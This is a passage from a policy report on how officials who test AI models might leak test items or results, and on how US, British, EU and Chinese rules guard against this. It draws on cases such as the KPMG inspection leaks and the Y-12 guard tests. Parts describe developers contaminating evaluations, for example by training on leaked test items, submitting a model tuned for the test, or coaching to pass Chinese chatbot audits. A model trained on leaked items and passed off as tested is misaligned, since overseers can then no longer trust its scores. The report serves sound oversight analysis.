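Officials can also react to a possible conflict more strictly than the rules require. The White House ended Collin Burns's brief appointment as CAISI's director after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk. Some officials thought the decision stemmed from the administration's feud with the company, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times.

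The Commerce Department gave a different account, saying it had chosen Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reported that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

Conflict-of-interest law would not have barred Burns from the job. He would have had to sell any Anthropic shares he owned and stay out of tests of Anthropic's models for a year after leaving the company. None of the accounts says whether he owned shares.

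There was still a practical case for choosing someone else. In April 2026 CAISI had testing agreements with only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Burns had worked for both. Even if only the Anthropic job was recent enough to require recusal, Burns would have had to leave one of the two agreements to a deputy. But if officials objected to Burns because they were angry with Anthropic, the decision had little to do with conflict-of-interest rules, which apply equally to former employees of every developer.

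### Contractors that also work for developers

Section 208 does not cover contractors' employees. Federal purchasing rules require some contractors to screen staff for personal conflicts, but mainly when those staff help an agency buy goods or services. A contractor's employee who tests models for CAISI could therefore own shares in a developer unless the contract forbids it.

Other purchasing rules cover the firm itself. An organisational conflict of interest arises when a contractor's other business could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage. For example, a firm might grade a model leniently because it also sells services to the developer, write a test that suits one of its clients, or use secrets from one contract to win another. The official in charge of the contract must look for such conflicts and can hire a different firm, require separate teams or limit the firm's future work.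 The agency can also waive the rule. These rules apply because CAISI would be buying the contractor's services, even though it is not buying the model.

The consulting firm Accenture has a relationship with Anthropic that could create a conflict of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture's evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to that of its employees. Another part of Accenture's business helps promote Anthropic's products to companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Accenture referred NPR to press releases that did not mention the possible conflict, and Anthropic did not respond. Federal purchasing rules do not govern this private arrangement, but they would apply if CAISI hired Accenture to test Claude.

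Refusing payment from AI companies removes only part of a tester's conflict of interest. METR takes no such payment, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. CAISI has a similar incentive, because it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

### Whether strict rules would leave enough testers

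The main objection to stricter rules is that too few qualified people would accept them. The Office of Legal Counsel cited President Kennedy's 1961 warning that ethics laws could create unnecessary obstacles to recruiting qualified people. OPM called the possible loss of unvested shares an "existential challenge" for the Tech Force, because so many of the people it wants to hire are paid partly in shares.

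Shontell (2025), in *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?*, made a similar case for Sacks, arguing that having someone who understood AI was probably worth the risk of an experienced investor profiting from government policy. Shontell still wanted full transparency and no major conflicts.

Agencies have good reason to hire people from developers for their expertise, but this does not justify letting them keep their shares. Selling shares costs recruits money but does not reduce their skill. Some bank supervisors accept a complete ban on bank stock, even though they also need people who understand the industry. Unvested shares are a harder case, because a recruit usually cannot sell them and loses them by resigning. To attract such a recruit, an agency could offer higher pay, if the law allowed it.

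Recusal reduces the expertise available to the office. If CAISI had six specialists in biological tests and three had recently left the same developer, only the other three could test that company's models. If it had only two specialists and both had recently left that developer, nobody could. The impartiality rule lets the agency authorise someone who recently worked for the developer to take part when it has no good substitute.

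Universities and nonprofits could supply some testers without recent ties to a developer. But Hatheway noted that many academics depend on corporate partners for computing power, so they may have conflicts too. The most reasonable arrangement is probably to recruit freely from developers, require permanent testers to sell their AI shares, and keep them off work involving their old employer for at least a year. People still employed by a developer should do work other than testing.

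### Leaks without a financial motive

Conflict-of-interest rules mainly prevent people from taking part in a matter. They do not directly forbid leaks, and recusal alone does not cut off access to information. A recused tester may still sit beside colleagues working on the case or be able to open its files.

The rules also miss many personal loyalties. Under the impartiality rule, an official whose brother works at Google has a conflict, but a best friend's job there does not automatically create one. Officials can ask for advice about any relationship that might make others doubt their impartiality, but the agency depends on them to recognise the problem and raise it. The rule also covers former employers for only one year, though someone who left a developer 13 months ago may feel as loyal to it as someone who left 11 months ago.

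Beliefs are even harder to regulate. A tester might think that one company takes safety more seriously than its rivals, and tell that company what the next test will include to help it stay ahead. The tester would have no shares to sell and no job offer to report. The agency could not solve this by rejecting applicants with strong opinions about AI, because many of the best-informed people have them, and screening civil servants for their political views would create a worse problem.

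Political pressure can cause a leak even when the tester does not want to help anyone. Suppose a White House aide asks a CAISI tester for an unreleased model's results and plans to pass them to a company the president favours. Neither the aide nor the tester has a financial interest in either company, so neither has anything to disclose or a reason to recuse themselves. The tester can refuse, but may fear being removed, because the White House reportedly removed a director of the same office over a past employer.

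## Leaks in other government inspections

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a government official passing AI test criteria or results to a developer without authorization. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because the testing is new, few people do it, and American reviews can stay secret. An agency that caught a tester leaking could also handle it as a personnel matter without announcing it.

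In the closest reported case, the information allegedly went from a developer to a tester. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported that the company did not say what the information was. The Wall Street Journal had reported that they allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation. The three dispute OpenAI's account, according to the Associated Press, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, said the complaint concerned communication with the evaluator METR. Neither account mentions a government official.

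Older forms of inspection do have documented leaks, and some of them led to detailed official reports.

### KPMG and the audit inspectors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American public companies. Congress created it in 2002 as a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Board picks a sample of each firm's audits, examines the working papers and reports the deficiencies it finds. It keeps the selection secret until it notifies the firm, because a firm that knew early which audits would be inspected could improve the papers for those audits and neglect the rest.

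The PCAOB's 2013 inspections found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 audits they covered by KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms. KPMG then hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on the team inspecting it. The main account of what followed is the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019). KPMG admitted the facts in it, but they do not bind the individuals involved.

Before leaving the Board in April 2015, Sweet copied confidential files, including the list of KPMG audits it would inspect that year and the criteria for choosing them. On his first day at KPMG, he had lunch with several partners, including David Middendorf, who ran the firm's audit quality group. Middendorf asked whether the Board planned to inspect a particular bank's audit. Sweet testified that Middendorf told him the next day to remember where his paycheck came from. Within about a week, Sweet had sent his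 new managers the full list.

KPMG had already locked most of the files on the list, so it could not easily change them, but the warning helped some partners prepare for the inspectors' questions. Sweet also gave the selection criteria to a consultant KPMG had hired to predict future inspections. In 2016 he sent a colleague the Board's confidential comments on another firm's audit of a Spanish bank, to help KPMG win business from a different Spanish bank.

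Sweet's friend Cynthia Holder still worked at the Board and wanted a job at KPMG. She sent him a confidential document in May 2015, and in June she told him that the Board had cancelled one of its planned inspections. The SEC's *In the Matter of Cynthia Holder* (2018) alleges that between the two leaks she recused herself from KPMG work so that she could apply to the firm. KPMG hired her that August.

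The next leak came from Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspections leader who had missed a promotion in March 2016. Later that month he phoned Holder and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients whose audits the Board planned to inspect. The SEC alleged that he got the names from a database he had no reason to open, because by then he was inspecting a different firm.

This time KPMG had issued its audit reports but could still edit the files, because its staff had 45 days to finish assembling the paperwork. Middendorf told colleagues to use the list to protect the firm from further criticism by its regulators. A team reviewed the paperwork for seven banks on the list and suggested changes. To hide the review's purpose, a partner sent a false explanation to the people in charge of 35 bank audits.

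KPMG's results improved sharply. In its 2016 inspections, the Board did not criticize how KPMG had audited banks' general allowances for bad loans, a long-standing weakness at the firm. It also picked two of the reviewed audits as successes worth studying. Thomas Whittle, the partner responsible for inspections, worried that the deficiencies would return if KPMG could not get the next year's list, and that their return would be hard to explain.

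After the leak became known, the Board inspected ten other bank audits and found deficiencies in how KPMG had checked loan losses in six of them. Inspectors who knew about the cheating may have looked harder, and ten is a small number. Still, the difference between these audits and the leaked sample would be expected if KPMG had improved the audits in that sample but not its auditing in general. An AI agency that suspected a leak could similarly compare a model's score on the old test items with its score on new ones.

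In February 2017 Wada gave Holder a list of 47 clients, which she understood to be the final list for that year. Middendorf called it "too good not to use". When Sweet warned one partner about a coming inspection, the partner suspected that the firm had obtained confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which reported the matter to the Board. The leaks had gone on for almost two years.

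### The penalty and the lost convictions

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in June 2019 for misusing PCAOB data. According to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), the settlement also covered auditors who had cheated on the firm's own training exams, some of whom lowered the pass mark by changing a number in a web link. The PCAOB (2022) later fined KPMG's former head of audit, Scott Marcello, $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved in the data misuse.

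Prosecutors charged Middendorf and Wada with wire fraud and conspiracy to defraud the SEC, but the case eventually failed. In March 2019 a jury convicted them of wire fraud and acquitted them of the conspiracy charge. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both stayed free on bail while they appealed.

The wire fraud convictions depended on the inspection lists being the Board's property. The trial judge had thought they were, because the Board spent time and resources making them. After the 2022 *Blaszczak* ruling on Medicare rates, prosecutors conceded in a July 2023 filing (*Motion Information Statement*, U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit) that the lists had value only for regulation. They also accepted that the defendants had not tried to obtain the staff time behind the lists.

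None of the six was left with a conviction in the case. The law firm King & Spalding reported that the court granted the government's request to send the case back for dismissal in December 2023. Wada's lawyer told Law360 that his client had committed no crime (*2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*). A judge cleared Holder the following March, although she had pleaded guilty and served eight months. Sweet, Whittle and a third partner, David Britt, had also pleaded guilty and had their convictions thrown out, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024).

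This is discouraging for anyone who wants to prosecute a leak of AI test items. An inspection list is more like a set of test items than Medicare rates are, because the list and the test items are both secret samples that lose their value when the company being tested sees them. The conspiracy charge did not depend on property, but the jury did not convict on it. Another jury might decide differently, especially if there were clearer evidence that the official and the company had agreed to deceive the agency.

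The Board's ethics rules were stricter than the federal rule on nonpublic information, because they still applied to employees after they left. Employees also had to certify that they were following the rules. Sweet took the files with him despite both requirements.

### The mock attacks at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. The Energy Department tests the guards there by staging mock attacks. On June 26, 2003, the guards won all four scenarios, though computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two.

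The site's manager found this suspicious and eventually called in the Department of Energy's inspector general. According to the inspector general's report, *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), someone had let two of the guards watch the simulations of all four scenarios the day before the exercise. The inspector general withheld details of how this happened, for privacy reasons. The guards, who worked for the contractor Wackenhut Services, denied that the preview had affected what they did.

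The inspector general's staff watched the simulations and found that certain events revealed which scenario was under way. Richardson, the deputy inspector general, told Congress in *Statement of Herbert Richardson* (2004) that the defenders could have used those events to identify the target as soon as an attack began. He called the results tainted and unreliable.

Investigators also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that since the mid-1980s, contractors' managors had been giving guards details of upcoming exercises, such as which building and wall would be attacked and what the target was. Before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, managers reportedly told the guards the exact number of attackers about three weeks ahead. Others said managers had replaced scheduled guards with better-prepared ones. An AI developer could do something similar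 by submitting a version of its model tuned for the test.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found these witnesses credible but had no documents to support their accounts, and two Wackenhut employees accused of involvement denied it. The evidence is therefore strong for one exercise and much weaker for the twenty-year pattern.

The inspector general did not establish a motive. Wackenhut had a financial incentive to get good results because its fee depended partly on its performance. Its staff also helped plan the tests. The inspector general recommended considering the findings when setting the fee and asked the department to reconsider whether one contractor should both plan the exercises and take part in them. Managers agreed with the recommendations, and the public report mentions no prosecution.

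Nine years later another test leaked at the same site, this time after inspectors deliberately sent it to a contractor. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), headquarters staff emailed the site a written test of the guards' knowledge to have it checked for accuracy. They encrypted the message and addressed it only to designated "Trusted Agents", but did not tell the recipients how to protect the test. The company running the site forwarded it to a manager at the guard contractor, who passed it to two officers. One of them sent it to shift captains as a training aid, and it spread to the guards who were due to take the test.

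An inspector noticed a copy of the questions in a patrol car at about 11 p.m. the night before the test. The department's inspectors then suspended testing while they rewrote the questions. Everyone involved said they had not meant to cheat. The inspector general doubted this, partly because the document was clearly marked as a test. One officer's covering email had also warned that it "would not be a good idea" for a guard to have the questions during an audit. The contractor later dismissed the officer because it thought he had been untruthful about an altered copy of that email.

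The inspectors had consulted the contractor because federal officials at the site lacked the expertise to check the questions. AI testers may have the same problem, because the developer often knows best whether a test works properly on its model. In one British test, OpenAI supplied the malicious queries. If a tester asks a developer's engineer to check a task, the engineer might forward it to the team training the model.

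Outside firms can also help write the tests. In October 2026, Scale AI announced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions and the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a Scale executive said the data was "held out", meaning developers should not have been able to train on it. Unless Scale deleted its copy, a private company now holds the questions too.

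### The chemist who traded on drug approvals

Cheng Yi Liang was a chemist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies can sell new drugs in the United States. His job gave him access to a password-protected database that tracked drug applications. From July 2006 to March 2011, he used it to trade drug companies' shares before the FDA announced its decisions. The SEC (2011) counted at least 27 such announcements about 19 companies. He bought shares before good news and sold or bet against them before bad news.

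Liang traded through seven accounts in other people's names, including one belonging to his 84-year-old mother in China. He used the information himself, and prosecutors did not accuse him of tipping off a drug company, so this was not a leak in the strict sense. But the case shows how long an official can exploit confidential decisions without being stopped.

According to the Department of Justice's *Former FDA Chemist Sentenced to Prison in FDA Insider Trading Case* (2012), Liang left the trading off his annual confidential financial report, although it earned him about $1,040,000 in 2009 alone. Such a report can help an honest official notice a conflict of interest, but it reveals little about an official who is willing to lie on it.

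The SEC's Market Abuse Unit referred the case to prosecutors, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FDA Chemist Sentenced to 60 Months in Prison for Insider Trading*. Officials have not said publicly what first drew the unit's attention. On January 6, 2011, investigators installed screen-capture software on Liang's work computer. The criminal complaint, summarised in the Department of Justice's *FDA Chemist and Son Charged with Trading on Inside Information*, alleged that on January 18 he read a memo recommending approval of Viibryd, an antidepressant. Within minutes, accounts he and his son controlled bought 4,875 shares in the drug's maker. The FDA approved Viibryd three days later, and the trades in the company made about $380,000.

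Liang pleaded guilty to securities fraud and making a false statement. In March 2012 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison. The judge had already ordered him to forfeit $3.7 million. Prosecutors dropped the charges against his son, according to BioSpace's *Former FDA Chemist Gets 5 Years for Insider Trading*.

The Department of Justice's charging document, *United States of America v. Cheng Yi Liang* (2011), cited the federal ethics rule on nonpublic information to show that Liang owed the FDA a duty. An AI tester who breaks that rule usually risks only discipline, but in an insider trading case the rule can help prove a serious crime.

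### Why people leaked, and how they did it

| Case | How long it lasted | Known or likely motive | Channel | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | Almost two years | Jobs, friendship and a missed promotion | Copied files, emails and phone calls | A KPMG partner became suspicious |
| Y-12, 2003 | One confirmed exercise; alleged since the mid-1980s | Not established | A preview of the simulations | The guards did better than predicted |
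| Y-12, 2012 | About a week | Disputed | Forwarded emails | An inspector saw the test in a patrol car |
| FDA | Nearly five years | Money | A database, then share trades | The SEC referred the trades to prosecutors |

Only Liang clearly acted for immediate profit. Holder leaked while she was seeking a job at KPMG, and the SEC alleged that Wada was also seeking one during his 2017 leaks. Darleen Druyun, the Air Force official who favoured Boeing, had also been arranging a job with the company. This motive applies well to AI testing, because a tester who wants to return to the industry has only a few leading developers to choose from.

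The pressure to share confidential information can continue after an inspector changes jobs. According to the SEC, Sweet believed that his position at KPMG was insecure and that sharing what he knew would make him look like a team player. A former CAISI tester who joined a developer could easily face similar pressure when new colleagues ask questions.

Conflict-of-interest rules would not have prevented all of these leaks. Holder followed them by recusing herself, but then told Sweet about the cancelled inspection. Wada was angry about a promotion and had a friend at KPMG, but he would not have had to list either fact on a financial form.

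### Whether an AI leak would come to light

KPMG needed many people to use the lists. Staff had to review the files, suggest changes and warn the partners in charge, and any of these people might have asked where the information came from. A developer could exploit leaked test items with far fewer people. One engineer might add the items to a model's training data without telling colleagues what they were.

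The KPMG partner who became suspicious could tell that something was wrong because the firm was not supposed to know about inspections before the Board announced them. An engineer at an AI developer, by contrast, expects to hear from government testers, so a colleague who passed on details of a coming test might seem to be relaying authorised feedback.

The Y-12 manager had a prediction to compare with the result. AI testers could make similar predictions from a model's scores on other tests, but those predictions would be less reliable. New models often improve by large and unexpected amounts, so a surprisingly good score would look less odd than guards winning a battle they were predicted to lose.

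Share trading is easier to monitor. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, describes how the SEC gets nonpublic information about drug approvals from the FDA and uses it to look for suspicious trades. No similar arrangement between the SEC and CAISI appears to be public. The SEC would also have fewer trades to examine, because few AI developers have listed shares. Liang traded before at least 27 announcements, but an AI tester might trade only once, which would be harder to detect.

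Because there are few testers, investigators who suspected something could narrow their search quickly. If only six people had seen a result, they could soon check whether any of them had traded. But people in a small office can be more reluctant to report a colleague, and a tester who does may find it hard to remain anonymous.

These cases do not show how often officials leak, because they include only leaks that someone discovered, which are probably not typical. Sweet emailed the inspection list, a guard kept the test in a patrol car, and Liang read confidential files on a work computer while investigators recorded his screen. A tester who told a friend the pass mark once, in person, would leave no such evidence.

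## How Britain, the European Union and China guard testing information

Britain tests AI models by agreement with developers, much as the United States does. The European Union can order a developer to give inspectors access to its model. China requires most public chatbots to pass a government test before launch. The EU and China have confidentiality duties written for AI testing, while Britain relies on general law about official information.

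| | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The AI Security Institute, by agreement | The Commission's AI Office or outside experts, under legal powers | The developer, then provincial and national internet regulators |
| What is secret | Test items, detailed methods and unpublished results | Developer material, unpublished results and much of the case file | The regulators' own questions and developer material, but not the published pass marks |
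| What binds the testers | The Civil Service Code, official secrets law and the law of confidence | Article 78 of the AI Act and the EU's professional secrecy rules | Article 19 of the 2023 measures on generative AI, and secrecy laws |
| What developers are told | Findings and advice, ideally before release | The reasons for an evaluation, and preliminary findings if the Commission may impose a fine | Whether they passed, with feedback that can be unclear |

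### What the British institute shares

The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer, but it lacks direct regulatory powers. It does not certify models as safe because it considers the science too immature, so British testers have no official pass mark to leak. However, the institute wants to define in advance which results would put a model over a danger threshold.

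Staff at the institute belong to groups with different levels of access, and each group has a list of members. If a result leaked, investigators could start with the lists for the groups that had access to it.

The AI Security Institute wants regular technical discussions with a developer's own evaluators before and during a test, and time to report its findings before the model is released. The developer explains its safeguards and shares its internal test results, which the institute uses to check its own findings.

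Developers can also infer something about the results from how a test proceeds. Under a system the institute was still developing in 2024, testers start with automated tests that take a few days. If the results are worrying, they do one or two weeks of partly manual work, and specialists spend several weeks on the most serious cases. A company that sees the specialists arrive can guess that the earlier results were worrying.

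The institute uses one set of tasks to work out how to get the best performance from a model and a separate set to score it. It does this to avoid overestimating the model's ability, but it could also help with confidentiality, because testers could discuss the first set with a developer's engineers without revealing the second.

Developers publish some of the British institute's findings. Transformer noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities the institute had found. Since companies write these reports, they probably have a large say in which findings appear.

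Findings can also reach the top of government quickly, because the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser. As with CAISI's informal reports to the White House, written rules would help. They could state which results an official with two jobs may take from one to the other.

### Civil service and official secrets rules

The institute's civil servants must follow the Civil Service Code, which forbids them to disclose official information without authority. This duty covers all four kinds of testing information and continues after they leave. The usual penalty is disciplinary action, up to dismissal. The government can also ask a court to stop a former official from revealing confidential information.

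The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes some leaks a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years. It applies to current and former officials and to government contractors, but covers only certain subjects, such as defence, intelligence and international relations. For most officials, prosecutors must also show that the disclosure was damaging or likely to be. Leaking a hacking task based on a software flaw that British intelligence had discovered could well meet that test.

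Another part of the Act covers information whose disclosure is likely to lead to a crime. That might include a working method for getting a model to help with a cyberattack, but probably not a tip that every request in a safeguard test will be in English.

Prosecutors might instead use misconduct in public office, a common-law offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. They do not have to show that the information was property, which was the problem in the American Medicare case. In 2015 a court imprisoned a Ministry of Defence official who had sold stories to the *Sun* newspaper. But the misconduct must be serious enough to amount to an abuse of the public's trust, and an unpaid tip to a friend might not be. A bill introduced later in 2025 proposed replacing the offence with new statutory ones.

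A developer could sue for breach of confidence if its secrets leaked, but not if only the institute's own test items leaked to a rival.

### Ian Hogarth's AI investments

In June 2023 the British government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the institute. He owned shares in several companies working on AI models or their safety. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government promised that he would sell such holdings and that officials would make regular checks as the taskforce's work changed.

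*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes his agreement with the department's most senior civil servant. Officials judged four of his investments to be directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He gave up his shares in the first three, and also sold his stake in the AI company Faculty, which officials had considered out of scope. He kept a shareholding in Stability AI but arranged to receive no personal gain from it.

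He sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he took the job, so he could not profit from anything he learned or decided between then and the sale. If a stake had been worth £100,000 in June and £150,000 when he sold it, he would have received £100,000.

This was stricter than the waivers that let David Sacks advise the White House while keeping some related investments. It may also have cost Hogarth a lot of money, since investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in 2023 and roughly $1.75 trillion after it went public. The department did not publish the size of his stake, so outsiders cannot calculate how much he gave up.

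Hogarth, who remained a general partner at the venture capital firm Plural, also promised not to share nonpublic information from the job with his outside interests. He agreed to stay out of Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope, with an exception for funds in which he was only a minority passive investor.

Companies just outside that scope are the weak point. If Hogarth had learned that an unreleased model was about to become much better at writing software, he might have thought differently about investing in a small software company, even without telling anyone at Plural what he knew. A promise of confidentiality cannot stop knowledge from influencing someone's judgement, though no one has publicly alleged that Hogarth misused information.

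In a more recent dispute, Matt Clifford, the architect of Britain's AI strategy, resigned in September 2026 as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, because of his new role at Anthropic. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that Chi Onwurah, who chairs a House of Commons select committee, had raised the conflict of interest a week earlier. The agency does not test models for release, but the case shows how easily senior people in British AI policy can move to a developer.

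### The European Commission's power to test

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission has had the power to enforce those rules since August 2, 2026. Under *Article 92* of the Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model if other information is not enough to judge whether the developer is following the law, or to investigate serious risks across the EU, especially after a warning from a panel of scientists. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.

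Article 92 evaluations are investigations rather than a routine step before release, and many will probably concern models already on the market. None appears to have become public by early December 2026. But the AI Office already has material from developers, because companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to send it safety reports on their most advanced models.

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10. The Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces), or any access the developer gives its own employees, and it can fine a company that refuses.

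The regulation also addresses the problem of test items on a developer's servers by letting the Commission require the company to switch off any logging that could record what the testers do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Such an order is binding, unlike the similar promise in the code of practice, but the Commission would still need a way to check that the company had obeyed.

When the Commission requests access, the developer learns the purpose of the evaluation and the reasons for it. If the Commission later considers a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The developer then receives the documents mentioned in those findings, with business secrets removed.

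Outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the company can normally see more of the file, but may not pass it on to their client. This is useful when the file contains a rival's secrets. If one of these advisers takes a job with the company or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, the adviser and the company must tell the Commission. The adviser must also confirm that they no longer have access to the documents.

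The Commission does not have to show anyone its internal documents, which would probably include its test items, but it may disclose whatever it needs to prove a violation. If its main evidence were a model's answer to one question, it might have to reveal that question and stop using it.

The regulation does not provide for the continuous advice that British testers give. Before requesting access, the AI Office may discuss a model's internal tests and safeguards with the developer, but the process is mainly designed to produce a legal decision. Having fewer informal conversations probably reduces the risk of an accidental leak, but it also gives the developer less help in fixing its model.

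### Article 78 and the independence of EU experts

Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain in their work confidential. It protects trade secrets, source code and the effectiveness of inspections and investigations. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, must protect it against hackers, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

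Test results and developer material clearly fall under this duty. Test items written by the AI Office's own staff are less clearly covered, because the staff created them rather than obtaining them from someone else. But the EU's staff rules separately forbid officials to disclose nonpublic information they receive through their work, even after they leave. An EU official who gave a friend an unpublished scoring plan would therefore break a rule, as an American official would.

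The AI Act does not set a penalty for an official who leaks. The EU can discipline its staff, but criminal punishment depends on the law of a member state. A company harmed by a leak can sue the EU for damages. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the EU's Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay half the losses of an informant whose identity it had failed to protect.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) made the opposite criticism of Article 78, that it did too little to secure the disclosures regulators need. The post proposed giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. The July 2026 regulation moves toward this by combining broad access to models with specific limits on who can see the case file.

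The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets separate rules for the scientific panel that can trigger an evaluation. The panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. They may not work for an AI provider during that time or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

Panel members must declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant facts about close relatives, and update the declaration when their circumstances change. The Commission publishes these declarations, so outsiders can check members' declared interests, which they cannot do for most CAISI testers. Members also sign a confidentiality declaration, and the Commission can dismiss those who break it.

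The regulation sets no waiting period for people who have recently left a developer, and no maximum value for shares. Someone who resigned from Google last month would not be automatically excluded, but the Commission could decide they were not independent enough.

The rules are stricter for outside experts who carry out an evaluation. The Commission must consider their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared owners, managers, staff or resources. For example, if a firm did paid work for Anthropic in January, the Commission could still hire it to test a Google model in September, but would have to take the earlier work into account first.

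The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the developer's evidence is unmistakable. This makes it harder for a developer to remove a critical tester by complaining.

### How China tests chatbots before registration

China mainly tests what a chatbot says, including whether it criticises the Communist Party. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must assess it and register it before launch. In January and February 2026, 48 services completed this process, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. CAISI took about two years to complete its first 40 or so evaluations, though those were probably much more demanding.

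The Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, explains how to file a large model with regulators. The company sends the provincial internet regulator its safety assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its own test questions. It also provides one test account with additional content filters and another without them, so that officials can see what the model does on its own. The provincial office tests the service and, if satisfied, passes the application to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, for a second review.

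The regulators therefore receive developer material that would help a rival or someone trying to get round the filters. Article 19 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires the organisations and people who take part in these assessments to protect state secrets, commercial secrets and personal information, and forbids them to leak this information or illegally give it to others. This duty was written specifically for AI testing and appears to cover contractors as well as officials.

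Article 19 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) requires confidentiality "in accordance with law", which leaves the details to other legislation. It sets no penalty of its own and does not mention the regulator's test questions. A leaked list of unclassified questions might not be a state secret or a company's commercial secret, although China's revised secrecy law requires agencies to protect unclassified "work secrets" whose disclosure would cause harm.

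### Published pass marks and private coaches

The Chinese government publishes much more about its testing criteria than the American government does. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, describes how to build banks of test questions and score the answers.

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
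|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are safe | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test catches models that pass the second by refusing almost everything. A model that refused all 600 questions in the two refusal samples would get a perfect score on the second test but fail the last.

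Press reports sometimes merge these tests. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025), relaying the Wall Street Journal, described a single test with 2,000 questions and a 95% refusal rate. Under the standard, the 2,000 questions belong to the test with the 90% pass mark, and the 95% rate applies to the smaller set of questions that a model should refuse.

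Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, so they saw the criteria early. Other companies could read a draft from May 2024, which was not true of the White House's draft framework.

Companies normally build the question banks themselves and should update them at least once a month. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. It does not appear to require separate questions for training and assessment, so a company could raise its own score without making the model much safer in general. The regulators' tests can detect this only if companies do not know the questions in advance.

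*Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024) describes a Financial Times interview with a company that failed the first round of those tests for unclear reasons and passed after "guessing and adjusting". The Guangzhou guide tells applicants to make changes based on the provincial regulator's feedback, but does not specify how detailed that feedback must be.

Specialised agencies now help companies pass the tests, and 9to5Mac reported that people familiar with the process compared this work to coaching for an American college entrance exam. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes common reasons for rejection and reports that filing costs tens of thousands of yuan and involves months of review. Some local governments support only companies that have registered, which gives small firms another reason to pay for help.

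A coaching agency with 30 clients could work out which subjects the regulators test most often without a leak, by comparing its clients' rejections. That would be legitimate if the clients agreed to share their feedback. The agency's advice might look much the same if a regulator's employee had leaked the questions to it, but none of these accounts alleges that an official did so.

### When agencies share findings across borders

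The British and American testing offices have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing. When one office sends a finding to the other, the receiving country's law normally governs the people who hold it there. The sender can attach conditions but usually has to rely on the other government to enforce them.

Suppose the British institute finds a way round the safeguards of an unreleased OpenAI model and, with OpenAI's permission, sends the method to CAISI. An American tester at CAISI then describes it to a friend at Google. Only the American has leaked anything, and has probably broken the US Trade Secrets Act. British official secrets law would not normally apply to an American who leaked the method in the United States.

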